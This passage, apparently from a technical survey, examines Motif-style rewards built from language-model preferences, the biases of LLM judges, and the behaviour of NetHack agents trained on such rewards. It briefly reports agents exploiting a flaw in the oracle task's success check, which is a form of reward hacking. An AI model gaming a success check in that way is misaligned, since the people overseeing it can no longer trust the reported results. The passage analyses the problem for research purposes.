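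Some learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several such algorithms, adding potential-based bonuses leads to the same updates as starting the estimates at the potential and adding no bonus. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience can correct. Motif's reward, by contrast, is part of what the agent is trying to maximise throughout training. If the annotator overrated some event, further experience will only make the agent better at producing it.

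However, the theorem offers limited protection in a game like NetHack. It guarantees that the best possible policy for the task reward stays the best, but no agent in these experiments comes close to finding that policy, and the task reward may itself be a poor measure of good play. Agents trained on Motif's intrinsic reward alone outscored agents trained on the score itself. But the formula alone doesn't show whether the combined reward still favours the intended behaviour, so researchers have to check what the agents do.

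### Paying for the difference between scores

Lin and colleagues tested a reward close to the potential-based form. They trained a score function on a language model's rankings of successive states and rewarded the agent with the new state's score minus the old state's. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for a walking robot, between rewarding the current value of a potential and rewarding improvement in it.

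Their main reason for rewarding the difference in scores was the annotator's uncertainty. If a language model gives contradictory answers about two states, training draws their scores together, so the agent gets a reward of about zero for moving from one to the other. If the scores themselves were the reward, the agent would still get about the same reward in both states, and that reward might be large for no good reason.

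Lin and colleagues tried both rewards in three grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. When stronger language models supplied the rankings, agents in the grid worlds generally learned faster and ended with higher returns with the difference reward than with direct scores. In the robot tasks, the gains were smaller or absent. In the hopping robot task, direct scores worked better when the rankings came from weaker models. The difference reward was also much less sensitive to the size of the step penalty in the locked-door world.

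It still needed a penalty, and the theorem helps explain why. These agents had no task reward. If they had received exactly the bonus in the theorem, with a potential of zero at the end of the game, every policy would have earned the same total and there would have been nothing to learn. Lin and colleagues' formula leaves out γ and doesn't reset the final potential to zero. Before discounting, the agent's total is the score of its last state minus the score of its first. This rewards it for finishing in a good state but not for getting there promptly, since wandering in a circle doesn't lower its total. A penalty on each step, or a steeper discount, gives the agent a reason to get there sooner.

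### Paying for what an event may lead to

In Motif, "The door opens." was among the messages with the highest scores, along with messages about hidden passages and boulders pushed out of the way. Opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but a player values it because there may be gold, a staircase or a new part of the dungeon on the other side. Klissarov and colleagues call the reward for such an event anticipatory, because the event makes later rewards more likely.

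Such a reward resembles the value function V(s) in reinforcement learning, which is the discounted sum of future rewards that an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Agents normally estimate this function from experience, which takes a long time when rewards are rare. Motif can reward an agent for example at a door, before it finds anything new on the other side. A novelty bonus comes only after that discovery, and the learning algorithm must then trace it back to the door.

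Rewards at intermediate steps can make exploration much easier. In the earlier example, an agent choosing at random among four moves reaches a goal twenty moves away about once in a trillion attempts. If the agent also receives a reward after every fifth correct move, it will complete the first five moves about once in 1,024 attempts. Once it has learned those, it faces similar odds on the next five, and four such stretches take it to the goal. The rewards have to be in the right places, because the agent would learn to reach a reward at the end of a blind alley just as easily.

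Prompting Llama 2 to favour gold produced some further evidence of anticipation. Messages about gold rose in the ranking, as expected, but so did "The door resists!", which appears when the hero fails to open a closed but unlocked door. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the model anticipated gold behind the door. This is plausible, but "It's solid stone." also rose, and bumping into a wall does not obviously bring the hero closer to gold.

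Even a perfect value function would have to be used carefully as a reward. It would be ideal as a potential, because the best action in any state would then have an average total reward of zero and every worse action would have a negative one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But if the agent received the values directly as rewards, it would be rewarded for staying in a promising position without ever making use of it. For example, it might collect more reward over time by standing beside a treasure chest than by opening it. Motif's count reduces this danger by making the second reward for the same message very small.

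The 2024 study by Klissarov and colleagues describes a more principled way to combine a value estimate with a task reward, called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. It replaces the reward r with r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), averaged over the possible next states, where h is the estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. It also reduces the discount factor from γ to λγ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, which shortens the agent's effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to about 9. The agent relies on h for the value of what happens after that. How far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy depends on how much h differs from the best policy's value function. Motif adds its reward without reducing the discount factor to match, so it can count the same future benefit twice, once when the agent opens a door and again when it finds what is behind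 it.

The same researchers used a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal to test whether a language model's preferences produce something like a value function. They drew observations from all parts of recorded episodes, asked the annotator which of two showed more progress, and trained a reward model on the answers. When they plotted the reward model's output over one episode, the reward was concentrated at important moments, such as picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. The experiment illustrates the idea clearly, but any reasonable reward for the key and the door would probably have beaten such a sparse one.

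They also measured the resemblance in three domains by correlating the reward model with an agent's estimated value function at several points in the agent's training. The correlation was stronger for value functions from later in training, when the agent played better, so the language model's judgements looked more like a competent player's than a beginner's. The reward model also correlated with the value functions more closely than the environment's own reward did, but this is fairly easy to achieve when the environment gives most states the same reward.

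The strongest result came from Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns from coloured squares which letters are right. The researchers wrote a nearly optimal player in code and estimated its value function by playing out games from different positions and averaging the results. The language model's reward correlated almost perfectly with this estimate. But adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale doesn't affect the correlation, so the correlation can't be used to determine where the zero should be or how heavily to weight the reward against the task.

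Wordle is also a short, very well-known game, and a description of the board contains nearly everything a player needs to judge a position. In Eldrow, a version in which the researchers changed the meaning of the colours, the language model's feedback correlated very poorly with the optimal value function. The model also predicted a written description of the new rules less accurately than one of the standard rules, which suggests that the new rules were less familiar to it.

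## Errors and biases in the model's preferences

A language model that compares half a million pairs of messages will mislabel some of them. Fitting a reward model to the labels averages out random mistakes but preserves systematic ones, so the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Noise and bias

Suppose event A is always better than event B, but the annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. A then wins 90% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. If the annotator is wrong 30% of the time, the gap falls to ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The agent still gets more reward for A than for B, but the difference is smaller. A keeps its advantage at any error rate below 50%. At 50%, the gap is zero and the labels contain no information.

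More labels help with this kind of error, which statisticians call noise. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 independent labels is wrong only about 8% of the time.

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias. Suppose the annotator judges two events correctly but then adds 1.0 to the score of whichever has the longer description. Event A is better than event B by 0.5, but its description is shorter. The annotator therefore scores A 0.5 below B and chooses it only 38% of the time, while an unbiased annotator would choose it 62% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of −0.5, so the agent earns more reward for the worse event. With ten labels, A might still be chosen more often by luck, but with ten thousand it almost certainly won't be.

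Bias is most likely to reverse a preference when two events are close in value. If A were better by 2.0, the same bias toward length would reduce the gap to 1.0, and A would still rank higher.

The errors in Motif's preferences aren't independent. Llama 2 ran at a low sampling temperature, so it would mostly repeat a mistake if asked about the same pair again. Errors can therefore average out only across different pairs. A common message such as "The door opens." appears in comparisons with many other messages, and its score has to fit all those comparisons at once, so a few odd answers have little effect. But if Llama 2 misunderstands the message itself, that error affects every comparison that includes the message and biases its score.

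Motif's "neither" option and its cut at the median help with noise, but they do little against a bias that ranks a dull message in the top half.

### What Motif's rankings reveal

Klissarov and colleagues scored a held-out set of messages to see what the reward model had learned, and published some from the top and bottom of the ranking. Most of the rankings are sensible. The most preferred messages include "Welcome to experience level 3" and others that report finding a hidden door, descending the stairs or killing a newt. The least preferred include messages about failed commands and kicks aimed at a pet, and a request to confirm an attack on a character called Sneem.

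A few of the preferences are strange. The most preferred messages include "It's a wall.", which describes an obstacle, much like "It's solid stone.", and "The black naga hatchling bites!", which means that a monster has just hurt the hero. "You swap places with your kitten." is among the least preferred, although it is harmless. The bite may rank highly because it implies a fight, and the prompt's hint encouraged killing monsters. The wall is harder to explain. Llama 2 may have labelled the message badly, or the small network may have learned the wrong thing from reasonable labels, and the published rankings don't show which.

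The message "It's a wall." scores far above the median, so the cut at the median doesn't remove its reward. But Motif also counts repeated messages, so an agent gains little by bumping into walls again and again.

One possible cause of such errors is that Llama 2 confuses an informative message with a good event. Both of its published answers discuss how much information each message provides. Another message it highly prefers, "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol.", tells a player something about the level but doesn't describe an achievement. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* seems to have anticipated this confusion. Its prompt for labeling single NetHack messages as helpful or unhelpful warned the model that "helpful" did not mean informative to the player. Nobody has tested whether the same warning would have changed Motif's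 ranking.

Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general preference for longer messages and warned that it might make the reward worse, but they didn't measure it. It isn't visible in the messages they published, where the 22 most preferred average just under 30 characters and the 16 least preferred average just over 30. At the extremes, content seems to matter more than length. The bias may matter more in the middle of the ranking, where many messages describe nothing very good or bad and a slight preference for length can lift one above the median.

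Some preference for longer messages is also justified in NetHack. The game can report several events in one message, so killing a goblin and gaining a level produces a longer message than killing the goblin alone. A blank message usually means that nothing much has happened.

Llama 2's written explanations contain mistakes that don't show in its labels. In the example from the annotation stage, it mistook a staircase leading up for a way deeper into the dungeon. In the other published answer, it compared a blank message with "It's solid stone." and concluded that the hero was standing on a stone floor, when the hero had actually bumped into a wall. It still gave a reasonable label, "neither".

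Both labels were acceptable because the comparisons were easy. Any staircase is more promising than solid stone. But if Llama 2 had to compare a staircase up with a staircase down, the same misreading could lead it to label them equal, even though a player looking for the Amulet of Yendor needs to go down. FLAN-T5's error of treating NetHack as a first-person shooter could affect many more labels, since the model might judge every message by the goals of a different kind of game. Adding more pairs wouldn't correct either mistake.

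### Which text comes first

Most research on language models as judges uses chatbot answers, so its results apply only indirectly to game messages. Position bias is the tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it as part of a study of 21 models and about 541,000 judgments. The study used MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position half the time, and the paper reports how far each judge was from one half.

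Position bias varied widely between models. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, which means one position won about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges. When Norman and colleagues gave it the same pairs again, its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means identical answers. A judge that always chose the first text would score perfectly on this measure. Similarly, Motif's low temperature makes Llama 2's labels repeatable but no more accurate.

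The same model can have very different biases on different tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a similar test on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the order of the texts for 908 pairs. It chose the second text both times in 794 of these, and the first text both times in only one. But its bias on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. The two studies use different measures, but a contrast this large suggests that a good result on chatbot answers is weak evidence of how a model will handle event captions.

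One could test the captions directly by having Llama 2 label 1,000 pairs in both orders, which would take only about an hour and a half of GPU time. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such a test.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two options are close in quality. Many pairs of NetHack messages are this close, such as two messages about ordinary objects on the floor. The written analysis that Motif's prompt asks for may not reduce this bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges answered without first writing out their reasoning, although the average bias sometimes got worse.

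Fortunately, position bias is easy to neutralise, because the researcher controls the order. Statisticians have long known how to add order to the Bradley-Terry formula as a separate term, and *DIAL* (2026) applies this idea to language-model judges. In its simplest form, the probability that the judge prefers the first text is

P(first ≻ second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(first) − r(second) + β)))

where β is the bonus for coming first. If β is negative, the judge favours the second text.

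Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, and β is 1. When A comes first, its apparent advantage is 1.5 and it wins 82% of the time. When A comes second, it appears worse by 0.5 and wins 38% of the time. A dataset that always put A second would train the reward model to rank B above A. If the order is random, A wins about 60% of the time, and a reward model that isn't given the positions fits a gap of 0.40. The position bias then acts like noise, shrinking the gap without reversing it.

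Random ordering works for a bias of any size, because two equally good events each win half the time and a better event wins more than half. But a strong bias shrinks the fitted gap between events. If β were 2.35, the gap would be only 0.16, and it would take many more comparisons to distinguish it from zero.

Motif draws its messages at random, so a common message should appear about equally often in each position, but a rare one may not. A message that appears in only four pairs has a one in sixteen chance of being in the favoured position every time. Labelling every pair in both orders would prevent this but double the number of annotations.

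### Longer texts

Random ordering doesn't help with a bias towards longer texts, because "You kill the newt!" has 18 characters wherever it appears in the prompt. If the annotator adds a small bonus for each character, the labels look exactly as they would if longer messages really described better events. The sum r(m) + c × length(m) also assigns a score to each message m and fits the labels as well as any other, so more ordinary comparison data can't separate the true score r(m) from the bonus.

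Separating the effect of a caption's length from the effect of the event it describes would require changing the length while keeping the event the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a version of this approach with chatbot answers and five judges. In some pairs, the longer answer contained added filler. In others, the shorter answer was missing part of the content. All five judges chose the complete answer over the incomplete one 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 marked down answers with filler, while the other three tended to favour them. Overall, most of the judges preferred longer text, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter text.

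Norman and colleagues were more optimistic. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's choice was below 0.011. They suggest that length bias has become much less of a practical concern in recent models, though they tested only one prompt and don't claim that the problem is solved. A correlation so close to zero is slightly odd, because longer answers are often more complete and even an unbiased judge might choose them somewhat more often. The test with filler is more informative because it changes the length without adding anything useful.

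People also favour longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human judges. Replacing Llama 2 with human annotators might therefore reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

*AudioJudge* (2025) found that when two spoken answers had equal ratings, every model tested tended to choose the longer one. This had little effect on the overall ranking of the systems that produced the answers, partly because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and no system benefited especially from the bias. The bias could do more harm in reinforcement learning. A ranking averages over many answers, but Motif scores each message separately, and the agent can seek out messages with inflated scores.

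The agent can influence only which NetHack messages appear, not how long they are, because the game's programmers fixed the wording. In other environments, a model may write the captions from camera images, and requiring captions of roughly equal length could reduce the problem.

### Text that a model wrote itself

Some judges also favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) had several models judge answers to the same set of questions, then compared each model's ratings of its own answers with the other judges' ratings of them. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, where a negative figure means the model rated its own answers lower than the other judges did.

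The effect can extend to related models, although it is sometimes small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a small model's feedback won when a larger model from the same family was the judge, then subtracted the average win rate under the other judges. The difference was 3.80 percentage points for Gemma, 2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. All of them showed some preference for their own output, and nine of twelve combinations of different Qwen models showed a preference within the family.

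This bias is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high ratings it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgments of the same answers. The two studies that report percentages use other judges for comparison, which is a weaker check because those judges may have their own biases.

A model's bias toward its own writing can't directly affect Motif, because Llama 2 didn't write any of NetHack's messages. If a language model writes a robot's captions, the bias cancels out as long as the same model writes both captions in a pair. It would matter if the dataset mixed captions from different models, or captions from people and models.

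*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that self-preference may be part of a general preference for text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. This broader bias could affect NetHack messages, because Llama 2 might favour a familiar sentence over an unusual one that describes a better event. Familiarity, like length, is a property of the message itself, so random ordering wouldn't remove the bias. None of these studies tested event captions, and it isn't clear how large the effect would be for texts of only a few words.

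### How often the labels are correct

Klissarov and colleagues didn't compare Llama 2's labels with the choices of experienced NetHack players. This would have been a useful and fairly quick check, since a player who spent ten seconds on each pair could label 1,000 pairs in under three hours. Without that comparison, evidence about the accuracy of AI labels has to come from other tasks.

Norman and colleagues compared their judges with human preferences on MT-Bench and with objectively correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons that includes mathematics and coding. The table gives the results for five of the judges. Its agreement figures for MT-Bench exclude pairs that people considered tied.

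| Judge | Position bias | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Agreement with correct labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The five judges agree with people at similar rates, but their accuracy on JudgeBench differs widely. The two best are right more than 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which did well on MT-Bench, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers switched off lengthy reasoning in the models capable of it, so some might do better in normal use.

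Motif's question partly resembles both tests, since it calls for judgments that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a runed dagger is more useful than a tin, and for facts about the game, such as whether a staircase leads up or down. A judge that agrees well with people about chatbot answers could still often get such facts wrong.

Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was only about 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and they argue that the raw percentages greatly exaggerate how good the judges are. They attribute the difference between the percentages and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but this doesn't explain most of the difference. If chance agreement were one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

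Ties probably explain much of the rest. The percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all pairs. If this reading is right, the judges are fairly good at choosing a winner when people see one, but much worse at recognising ties. That would be a problem for Motif, which relies on the annotator to answer "neither" when two messages are equally unimportant.

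Even a high agreement rate doesn't show whether an annotator's errors are random or systematic. If an annotator agrees with players on 85% of pairs and its mistakes are random, a large dataset would mostly average them out. But if it is wrong about nearly every message that involves food, the agent would learn to eat badly. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to look at which pairs the annotator gets wrong.

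Researchers can check a model's labels without asking people when they know the reward. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, using Darkroom, a 10-by-10 grid where an agent earns one point for every step it spends on a goal square. They gave language models the goal's location and a list of the squares each of two agents had visited, and asked which list was better. The prompt explained the scoring. If both agents had reached the goal, the one with more points was better. If neither had, the model was to choose the one more likely to score well if the game continued, for example because it had finished closer to the goal.

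Dong and colleagues tried four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including one specialised for mathematics. All four did poorly, mainly because they couldn't accurately count how often the goal square appeared in a list. GPT-4.1, which the researchers present as a model that can use tools such as code, labelled all 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly with the same prompt. In a sample answer, ChatGPT wrote a few lines of Python to count the visits, found 68 in one list and 71 in the other, and chose the second.

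A perfect score on 100 pairs doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. Dong and colleagues also changed the model and added tools at the same time, so the test doesn't show how well the Qwen models would have done with code. Once a program has counted the visits, choosing the winner takes only another line or two of code. The result mostly shows that a language model can apply an exact rule if it has a reliable way to count, but Motif needs an annotator for situations where nobody has written down a rule.

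The Qwen models failed even though they had all the information they needed and a clear definition of success. Motif's captions avoid this difficulty because each describes what has just happened, leaving nothing to count. Longer records of behaviour give the annotator more context but also more opportunities to make mistakes.

### Whether larger annotators help

A larger model usually encodes more knowledge, so it should make fewer mistakes about what a message means. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by labelling the same pairs with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then training agents on each set of labels together with the task reward. Agents reached the third dungeon level more often as the annotator got larger. On the oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter model's labels also succeeded much more consistently than the others, although agents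 could succeed at that task without finding the real Oracle.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* reports a different result with newer models. The researchers reran Motif's published code with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as annotators. They found no significant difference between the two on the score or oracle tasks, and used the smaller model for the rest of their experiments.

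These results are compatible if the benefit of a better annotator levels off. Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Llama 2 7B, may have learned enough about doors, newts and staircases to label the messages that appear early in NetHack, which is as far as these agents usually get. But the comparison with Llama 3.1 used only five training runs for each model, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and it didn't include the staircase task where Klissarov and colleagues saw a clear improvement with size. Both experiments measured only the performance of the agents trained on the labels, not the accuracy of the labels.

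Size is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models from different families. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen 3 8B, but its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only about two percentage points higher. A larger model that knows more about the game may also have the same biases as a smaller one, or worse ones. *UDA* notes that larger and more capable models often show a stronger preference for their own answers. A larger annotator might stop mistaking a staircase up for a way down but still give too much credit to long messages.

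## What agents trained on this reward do

An agent may find ways to collect the reward that nobody would expect from reading the message rankings, even if the scores are sensible. Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif by training agents on five NetHack tasks: the score task, three staircase tasks and the oracle task. The agents had the same design and learning algorithm and differed only in their reward. Some trained on the task reward alone, some on Motif's reward alone, some on both, and others on the task reward plus a novelty bonus. Each result is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds.

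Klissarov and colleagues made the comparison with novelty bonuses fair by tuning the bonuses' weights. They tried six weights for Random Network Distillation, from 0.001 to 10, and ran similar searches for two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD. They changed the game's interface so that an agent could eat a random item from its pack, which the standard version mostly prevents. This probably makes starvation less likely, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in papers that use the standard interface.

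### Scores and staircases

Agents trained only on Motif's reward ended with higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues believe this was the first time that deep reinforcement learning with only an intrinsic reward had beaten training on the environment's own reward in a complex task where rewards are fairly frequent. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the score did better still, while none of the novelty bonuses significantly improved on training with the score alone. Motif's agents sometimes doubled the score of the agent whose games supplied the messages, so they weren't just imitating it.

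An agent trained on Motif's reward alone can outscore one trained on the game score. The score-trained agent learned to hurry down the stairs, since new levels bring points and gold, and it met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. Discounting may have encouraged the haste. With a discount factor of 0.999, a point that arrives 5,000 steps from now counts for less than 1% of an immediate point, but the final score counts it in full. Motif rewards small early successes, such as killing a newt, that also make the hero stronger.

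Motif's reward isn't entirely independent of the score, though, because the hint in the default prompt mentioned the score and the recordings came from an agent trained on it. The result shows that a reward based on a one-sentence hint about scoring and Llama 2's knowledge can be easier to learn from than the score itself.

The staircase results are more mixed. On the easiest version, where the agent only has to reach the second level, Motif's agents learned faster, but agents with Random Network Distillation ended with a higher success rate. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain why. Random Network Distillation's novelty bonus may fade as the first level becomes familiar, leaving the staircase as almost the only reward, while Motif keeps rewarding fights and doors because its count of repeated messages restarts with each game. But the staircase reward is weighted far more heavily than those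 rewards, so they should distract the agent only slightly.

Motif's advantage was clearer on the versions that require reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with Random Network Distillation. Agents with only Motif's reward made significant progress, and adding the task reward helped further. The paper reports in one place that the other novelty bonuses brought no benefit over Random Network Distillation, but in another that some of them helped agents reach the fourth level when combined with the task reward.

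On the oracle task, Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time, but almost never by reaching the Oracle. They exploited a flaw in how the game checks for success.

### How the agents play

Klissarov and colleagues also found that, on the score task, agents trained only on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels than agents trained on the score alone. Agents trained on both rewards also fought well, but used that strength to go deeper into the dungeon. They died sooner than the agents trained only on Motif's reward, but collected more gold and scored higher.

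The agents differed most sharply in how they treated their pet. Every NetHack hero starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, that fights monsters and can pick up objects. The score-trained agents killed it in 99.4% of games, with a spread of only 0.63 percentage points. Killing the pet earns points and also leaves more monsters for the hero to kill for points. Agents trained with only Motif's reward killed their pet in 33.4% of games, with a spread of 25.14 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, as in the main results, the training runs ranged from those whose agents rarely killed the pet to those whose agents killed it in most games.

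Klissarov and colleagues present this as evidence that Motif's reward captures a human intuition, since most people wouldn't kill the pet unless the game forced them to. Llama 2's labels do reflect that intuition, but the cut at the median removes any direct penalty for harming the pet. Motif's agent may kill its pet less often simply because it lacks the score's incentive to do so. Measuring how often an agent with only a novelty bonus kills its pet would help test this, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report that figure. Motif's agent also still kills its pet in one game out of three, which is very different from how they say most people play.

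The broader claim, that Motif's agents play more like people, has similar weaknesses. Klissarov and colleagues compared the agents only with one another, although *Dungeons and Data* had already made a large collection of human games available. A sensible player would live longer and gain experience before descending, but any agent with a reason to keep collecting small rewards would be expected to do the same, because the rewards stop when the hero dies. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Motif's agents avoid some of the reckless habits that the score encourages.

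### What the language model adds

The control that values every message equally and keeps only the count gives the same reward for a new error message about an unknown command as for one about a hidden passage. Klissarov and colleagues tested it on the score task, the fourth-level staircase task and the oracle task, both alone and with the task reward. Motif beat it, which shows that knowing which messages describe good events matters.

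That knowledge might have come from the person who wrote the prompt. The "zero-knowledge" prompt tests this by leaving out the one-sentence hint about monsters, gold and stairs. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still did well on the score task, so Llama 2 could work out roughly what good play looks like without the hint. Restoring the hint improved scores significantly.

Neither control shows that a language model was necessary. Someone who knows NetHack could write a short list of good phrases, such as "You kill" and "hidden door", and reward the agent for each. The list would take perhaps an hour to write and would be an informative baseline. Klissarov and colleagues would presumably answer that hand-written rewards take new work for each environment. That is true, but then the language model's advantage would be convenience more than better play.

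### Steering with a sentence

Changing the prompt can change what the agent pursues. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with the gold, descent and combat versions of the prompt, with five runs for each version. The table compares these agents with agents trained using the zero-knowledge prompt.

| Instruction | Change in the intended behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
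| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

All three agents changed their behavior in the intended direction, but the effect on descents was small. One reason may be that a player can kill a newt whenever one turns up, whereas descending requires finding the stairs and surviving the next level. The choice of baseline may make the results look better. An agent trained with the default prompt would probably be harder to improve on, because that prompt already mentions monsters, gold and stairs.

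The instructions also contained prohibitions. The combat prompt, for example, included a rule never to prefer agents that collect gold or go down the dungeon. The results cover only the behaviour that each prompt encouraged, so they don't show whether the agents complied. Motif's reward is also poorly suited to enforcing a ban. If Llama 2 follows the instruction, messages about gold rank lowest and earn zero reward, so the agent has no reason to seek gold but isn't penalised for picking it up.

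Klissarov and colleagues compared how messages ranked under the combat prompt and the zero-knowledge prompt. Most of the messages that rose furthest under the combat prompt were about fighting, as intended, but one was "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays when the hero is about to attack the pet. The prompt did not specify whom to fight, and Llama 2 apparently interpreted it literally. "The goblin hits!" and "The jackal bites!" also rose, so the reward favoured being attacked as well as attacking.

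This shows that the reward changed, but not how often the agents attacked their pets. The game shows the question about the dog before the player confirms the attack, so an agent could collect the reward and then answer no. Still, one reasonable-sounding sentence weakened the reward's apparent protection of the pet. A person steering an agent this way has to think of such exceptions in advance or look for them afterwards. Small changes of wording are less of a concern on the score task, where a reworded version of the default prompt made no significant difference to the agents' scores.

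### Scores, code, similarity and preferences

In a 2024 study of sequential decision making, Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways to get a reward from a language model. The agents received no reward from the environment. With direct scoring, the model reads an observation and rates the progress it shows from 0 to 5. With code, the model writes a program that computes the reward from facts about the environment, such as an object's position. The embedding method uses a separate model to convert the observation and a description of the goal into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The fourth method, also used in Motif, trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the language model's preference labels.

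The experiments used four environments. MiniWob-Hard consists of five web-page tasks, such as ticking the right boxes. Wordle used a list of 200 words. NetHack used the setup from Motif. MetaWorld is a simulated robot arm observed through a camera, with three tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping an object into a hole. Llama 3 judged the text observations, and PaliGemma, a small model that accepts images, judged the camera images. Each result is an average of ten runs.

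Preferences were the only method that produced a useful reward in all four environments. Direct scores did nearly as well on MiniWob-Hard, where episodes are short and don't vary much, but fell far behind on NetHack. This is probably because a model can compare two events, such as finding a hidden door and bumping into a wall, more reliably than it can decide whether finding the door deserves a 3 or a 4. The NetHack prompts for both methods gave the same background and hints, so the difference probably comes from asking for a comparison instead of a score.

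The embedding method did worst overall. Texts can have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even when one describes success and the other failure, so "The door opens." and "The door resists!" may both seem close to a goal that involves doors. Some of the gap may also reflect a weaker model, because the text embeddings came from a small sentence encoder, while the preferences came from Llama 3.

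In MetaWorld, preferences and scores differ less than their names suggest. In the published prompt for preferences, PaliGemma sees two images in turn and must say whether each one satisfies the task. A label would then combine two separate answers, so the model never has to compare the images directly.

Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose actions directly. They used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones that supplied the preferences, gave it example solutions, and had it reason step by step and go through rounds of self-criticism. It matched the preference-trained agents on MiniWob-Hard and did poorly elsewhere. To find out why, they ran two multiple-choice tests on a language model. In one, it saw an observation and an action and had to pick which of two observations came next. In the other, it saw two successive observations and had to pick which of two actions connected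 them. It performed relatively poorly on both. When it had to write out the next observation instead, it was right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% on Wordle and never on NetHack.

This fits Motif's assumption that judging is easier than acting. The model could recognise progress without being able to predict what an action would do. Wordle fits less well, because its rules are simple and the model still played badly. Klissarov and colleagues concede that other factors must be involved. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these results don't show how well current models would play.

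Finally, the study compared preference-based rewards, which averaged 89.93 across the environments, with rewards designed by people, which averaged 86.3. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean a language model designs better rewards than an expert, who could always put more knowledge into the reward. Also, the MetaWorld result comes from a version of PaliGemma that had received extra training.

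### When written code catches up

Code did badly in the main comparison partly because it needs facts to work with. A program can easily reward a robot for moving an object closer to a hole if it receives the coordinates of both, but it can't do much with a grid of coloured pixels. Klissarov and colleagues tested what it would take for code to match preferences in MetaWorld:

| Source of the reward | Language model | Extra help | Success rate |
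|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from camera images | GPT-4o | None | 0% ± 1% |
| Code, from camera images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% ± 7% |
| Code, from position data | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% ± 1% |
| Code, from position data | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge | 10% ± 3% |
| Code, from position data | GPT-4o | None | 5% ± 3% |
| Code, from position data | GPT-4o | Background knowledge | 76% ± 6% |
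| Preferences, from camera images | PaliGemma | None listed | 72% ± 8% |

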